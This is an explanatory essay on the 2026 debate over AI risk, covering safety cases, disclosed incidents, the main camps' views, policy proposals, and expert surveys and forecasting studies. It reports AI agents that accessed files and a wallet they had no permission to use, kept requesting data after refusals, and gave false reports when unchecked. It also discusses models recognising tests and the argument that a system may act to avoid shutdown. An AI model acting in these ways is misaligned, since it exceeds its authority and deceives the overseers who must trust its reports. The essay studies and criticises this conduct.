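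It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability at a given time. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a poor test harness can make a model look far less capable than it is. Tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. The limitations Anthropic lists for its case include the possibilities that its models recognise tests more often than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

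Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause some disaster, a 10% chance of acting in a way that would cause it if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it does. The risk is then 0.05%. If a later model has a 90% chance of being able to cause the disaster and nothing else changes, the risk is 4.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the company would have to cut the product of the other two probabilities by a factor of 90. This would be harder in practice, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards.

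Without an inability argument, a case for safety therefore needs evidence about how models behave when they could do harm and whether safeguards would stop them in time. Neither kind of evidence is reassuring so far. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Evidence about safeguards is easier to get, since a company can have people or other models try to defeat them. But OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it disclosed in October only two or three months after they happened, and a safeguard that slow can't stop much. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and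 extended its monitoring.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, so that other scientists can reach their own view. She argues that companies' safety claims are currently too general for anyone to verify or disprove.

### Risk without "want" or "deceive"

A sceptic can accept that these incidents happened but object to how people describe them. On this view, software doesn't "want" data or "deceive" anyone, and talking as if it did moves responsibility away from the people who built and deployed it. Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors argued similarly in a 2023 statement that the harms follow from the acts of people and corporations.

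The objection is a fair criticism of much of the coverage. The headline of Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the agents as rebelling. A plainer account of the Australian case is that OpenAI ran software that could reach other people's computers, the software accessed files it had no permission to access, and the government didn't hear about it for about three months. This account makes it much clearer who should be held responsible.

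An explanation that avoids words for mental states can still misplace the blame. In Anthropic's four incidents, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic wrote to Congress that this mistake best explained the incidents, and that they shouldn't be read as a sign that Claude had bad goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint about this letter from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who notes that Anthropic later walked it back. The mistaken connection explains how Claude could reach real systems, but an explanation that stops there draws attention away from how Anthropic trained the model. A company can therefore find a mechanical description just as convenient as one that refers to mental states.

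Most of the analysis survives a translation into plainer terms:

| Usual description | Without mental terms | What someone could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wanted the data | It kept making requests after the site refused, until it had the data | How often it stops after a refusal |
| The agent knew it was wrong | Its written reasoning raised an ethical objection before it went ahead | Whether a monitor reading that text would have stopped it |
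| The agent deceived its developers | It gave them a false report | Whether false reports are more common when nobody seems to be checking |

The sceptic has good reason to object to "knew". Claude has wrongly described how it adds two numbers, so a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of what produced its behaviour. The text could still have alerted OpenAI. "Deceived" is harder to replace with "gave a false report", because it implies that the report wasn't an honest mistake. A system that makes honest mistakes should make about as many whether or not anyone is checking. If false reports increase when checks are absent, developers need to know, whatever they call it.

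The formula for risk doesn't include wants or beliefs either, and the calculation about cheating uses only rewards and frequencies. Even Russell's best-known argument about control can be made without assuming wants or beliefs. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. If it chooses its actions by their predicted results, plans that keep it switched on will tend to score better.

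The assumption that a system pursues the same goal everywhere is harder to defend. When people say that an AI "wants" something, they usually mean that it will still pursue it next month and in other situations, as a person would. Arguments that AI could gradually take control from people often depend on such lasting goals. OpenAI's cases show agents persisting within a single task, which is much weaker evidence of lasting goals than persistence across tasks would be. To test for such goals, researchers would have to give a model many unrelated tasks and see whether its unauthorised actions keep leading to the same result.

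## How each view of progress sets different risk priorities

Whether language models lead to AGI is one question, and whether people could lose control of AI is another. All four combinations of answers have defenders:

| | Losing control of AI is unlikely | Losing control of AI is a serious danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models won't lead to AGI | Yann LeCun | Steven Byrnes |
| Language models could lead to AGI | Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (in 2023) | Daniel Kokotajlo |

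LeCun calls LLMs a dead end, Dina reports, and he doesn't expect other kinds of AI to take over either. In Seoul in October, he said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (iNews24, 2026). He expects gradual progress in many fields rather than the sudden appearance of a superhuman system. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. LeCun's is 0%, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is almost 100%.

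Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects LLMs to fall short, but he thinks a more brain-like design will succeed and probably turn out very badly. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario that was common in AI safety a decade or two ago. A small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, and the system doesn't care whether people live or die. Byrnes says he is much closer to this view than most safety researchers are. He guesses that once such a design is good enough to matter at all, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the equivalent figure in *AI 2027* is in the millions.

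A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that LLMs also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years of research to develop. That is a good reason to doubt the speed Byrnes expects, but not the danger. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised that Claude Code was so capable while still friendly and open to correction. Byrnes still had a high p(doom), which is consistent with this because an LLM's good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that works differently.

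Belrose and Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers have far more control over a network than parents have over a child, because developers can read and change every number inside the network and training adjusts those numbers directly. Belrose and Pope also expected models to learn human values early in training, before any dangerous abilities, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. But developers can read the numbers without understanding them, and OpenAI had the same access to the models that broke into other organisations' systems this year.

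Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't fit neatly into either row. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and their argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs reach superintelligence first.

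People the table groups together can still disagree on what to do about AI. Marcus and Bender belong with LeCun, since they doubt that LLMs lead to AGI and don't expect AI to take over any time soon. But LeCun opposes slowing down, while Marcus has called for a public boycott.

### Better engineering

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this year's incidents with AI agents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He says the agents did exactly what people had asked, and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He proposes better engineering and safety standards. He also thinks executives who say that AI could kill everyone frighten the public and damage the industry.

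Bad sandboxes explain much of what happened in Anthropic's four incidents, but nobody had asked OpenAI's model to pay from a wallet it hadn't been given. LeCun also said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design before it can carry passengers, so similar standards for AI would be much stricter than any that AI companies face now.

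Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, agrees with LeCun that the debate is misguided. In an interview with *Libération* (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks letting it dominate public debate harms young people and technological development. He would rather study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

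### Labour, data and accountability

Bender, Timnit Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna prioritize harms that people already suffer. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

They are also concerned about labour. Bender cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort of building a machine-learning product goes into data work, such as labelling images. The people who do this work usually earn very little and have no job security, while a company that connects them with AI developers reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. Much of the rest of the training data comes from writers and artists who received no payment for it.

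Bender also argues that software makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, customers accept bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender responds that awarding contracts almost certainly requires judgement, so elected politicians are avoiding decisions that voters chose them to make.

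Bender and her co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper called in a 2023 statement for laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for what they build. Most of these laws would make sense even if Bender were wrong about what LLMs can do. Facial recognition, for example, can harm people when it misidentifies them, and also when it works well and a government uses it to track its critics.

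The camp mainly criticises people who worry about extinction for where their ideas come from. Bender summarises an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that the goal of building AGI belongs to a group of ideologies that have roots in eugenics and discount suffering today in favour of vast numbers of simulated people in the future. This might help explain why some people find the goal attractive, but it can't show that their estimates of the danger are wrong. Someone could reject those ideologies entirely and still worry about losing control of AI.

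### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, however fast it improves in the laboratory. They worry about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power more than about an AI that escapes control.

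They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve spam filters and other defences than rely on models to refuse. They would also fund research into AI's risks and require companies to report incidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few safeguards.

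So far the economy has behaved much as they expected. Todd found no large effect on employment or output. But resilience depends on defenders having time to prepare, and a hospital may take years to change how it works, while criminals can start using a new hacking tool the day it comes out.

### Strong regulation from a sceptic

Marcus is more sceptical of LLMs than most people and also more in favour of regulating them. He supports a dedicated AI agency, which he recommended to the US Senate in 2023. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) also wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. He criticises people on the technolibertarian right who treat liability as a reason not to regulate, because he thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules.

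On 9 September, Marcus called for a boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). One of his reasons was that companies were, by their own admission, doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent, and he quoted Hubinger's estimate. The next day, he told readers not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. These positions are compatible because a company that believes its product might kill everyone and builds it anyway is reckless even if the belief is false. It may be just as careless about smaller risks that are real.

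The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, that the companies' commitment to superintelligence makes them incapable of reform, so others have to intervene. He wants to stop the way these few companies pursue AI research, but not the research itself.

Marcus complains that people who predict extinction never explain in convincing detail how a superintelligent system would kill everyone. He also thinks their warnings attract investors and have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

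### Slowing or stopping

People who expect AI to escape control worry mainly that nobody may get a second chance. Regulators ordinarily learn from accidents, which wouldn't work if the first serious accident killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence and monitor anyone who owns more than a handful of the most advanced chips.

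In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the bill would pause all AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison. Marcus opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment.

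Even people who fear losing control may doubt that policies aimed at large-scale computing would work. If Byrnes is right that the dangerous design needs very little computing power, monitoring large stocks of chips would miss it. A pause on large training runs might even encourage researchers to look for methods that don't need them. Byrnes's view better supports working out now how to make a brain-like system safe.

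### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Several articles, including Hanna and Bender's, criticize people who warn of extinction for drawing attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes and replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the same complaint.

The accusation requires evidence that the warnings have this effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways they could. For example, warnings might increase hype and investment, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract money, that wouldn't show that they led anyone to neglect current harms. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation now.

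Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or how serious those outcomes would be.

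In the first study, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. One result in the second study did point towards distraction, as the headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third study, which was larger, found no such drop. In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

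This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short term. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because people can worry about both risks at once, but research money or parliamentary time spent on one isn't available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and leaves open whether warnings about extinction affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require records of what governments and funders did before and after they took up existential risk.

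Experts asked about both kinds of harm often worry about both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality.

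A catastrophe in this survey could mean over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so these percentages are not estimates of p(doom). The rankings are more useful than the percentages, and they don't divide neatly into present harms and distant ones.

### Why the disagreement persists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) provides some of the best evidence about why people disagree about AI risk. It describes an attempt to get 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to agree by having them work together for eight weeks in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80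 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that sceptics and concerned participants did little to change each other's forecasts over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute's earlier tournament had ended in much the same way.

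The two groups also agreed about how far AI would progress. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

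The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what humans did to many less intelligent species, so neither starting point was about LLMs.

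The participants looked for questions, to be answered by 2030, that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. Economic growth and most measures of AI progress would narrow it even less. The next benchmark is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about danger. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general, and the forecasts predate this year's incidents.

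Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Most saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they might not be able to control. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
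| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

So although belief in current methods and fear of catastrophe are separate, they tend to go together, and Byrnes is unusual. Field also found that the least worried people knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests explaining such ideas better. Knowing less may make people less worried, but it is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about it. In the adversarial collaboration, weeks of reading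 barely changed the sceptics' minds.

The survey was also small, and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and the safety researchers' average answers are all consistent with only seven of them having responded.

### What a threefold difference decides

The sceptic and the believer in the earlier example forecast a 16% and a 49% chance of AGI by 2030. Suppose both think that AGI, if it comes by then, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risks are

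0.16 × 0.10 = 1.6% and 0.49 × 0.10 = 4.9%

The believer's risk estimate is three times the sceptic's, but neither is small enough to ignore. If the catastrophe killed one person in a hundred, or about 80 million people, the sceptic's 1.6% would amount to 1.3 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur on the world's roads each year. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration agreed, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

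Someone who wants to dismiss the risk therefore needs more than doubts about LLMs. The assumption that matters most is how dangerous AGI would be if it came:

| Chance of catastrophe if AGI comes by 2030 | Sceptic's risk | Believer's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 0.049% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 44.1% |

Raising this assumption from 0.1% to 90% multiplies the estimated risk by 900, while changing one's mind about LLMs changes it by a factor of about three. Someone who doubts that LLMs lead to general intelligence but agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger would have more reason to worry than someone who thinks they do but agrees with Belrose and Pope.

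People also disagree about whether anything done now would help. Of the sceptic's 16% chance of AGI by 2030, 12 points come from the possibility that LLMs are a path to it and only 4 from other designs. Even by the sceptic's estimate, then, research on making LLMs safe addresses three quarters of that chance. Sceptics might still expect this research to be wasted if AGI comes from another design. The balance could shift towards other designs in later decades, which would give the sceptic more reason to fund work like Byrnes's.

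Measures to reduce the risk of catastrophe can also create new risks. Suppose a strict licensing law would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, which is 0.16 percentage points for the sceptic and 0.49 for the believer. If the law also created a 0.3-point risk of something equally bad by concentrating power in a few companies, the sceptic should oppose it and the believer should support it, because the believer's estimate of the original risk is three times as high. Both should support a cheap measure with no such side effect. The difference in their estimates doesn't determine how to weigh a possible catastrophe against someone being wrongly arrested this week, which is a large part of the disagreement between Bender and Kokotajlo.

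A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others, which nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, so two people who know the same things about the die could answer 17% and 67%. Similarly, LeCun might give a low number because nobody has demonstrated an AI takeover, and Hinton a high one because nobody has ruled it out.

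### Agreements and conflicts over policy

People on opposite sides of the debate support security measures. LeCun thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher named the same weakness as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. Both want AI systems contained, though they disagree about what a well-contained system might eventually do.

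Liability has support from several camps too. Marcus agrees with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and the investor Joe Lonsdale supports liability while opposing regulation. Liability also fits Bender's argument about accountability. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it far too little, because human extinction would leave no one to sue.

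Most camps want companies to disclose more, although not always the same things. Bender wants to know what data went into a model and who did the work. Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reports. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worried much less about AI, jointly proposed that companies publish their models' new capabilities and the case for their safety, and protect whistleblowers. One law could require all of these. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put most of the responsibility for reducing AI's risks on developers and governments but considered users and the public the most vulnerable, which is a good reason to let the public see the evidence.

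The sharpest disagreement is over whether to pause AI development. Sanders wants an immediate global pause, Marcus might accept a temporary one, and LeCun rejects any slowdown. There is also disagreement over whether to release powerful models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that letting many people build on them spreads power and helps defenders. People who expect those models to be dangerous in themselves see a risk in open release, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

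A slowdown agreed between companies may also break competition law, because the leading developers would have to promise one another not to compete on speed. Hawley complained in September that AI executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law as a reward for warning that the end of the world was near, and Marcus agreed with him. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may think the extra time easily justifies such an exemption. Marcus already considers these companies' power one of the dangers, and the exemption would let them coordinate more closely.
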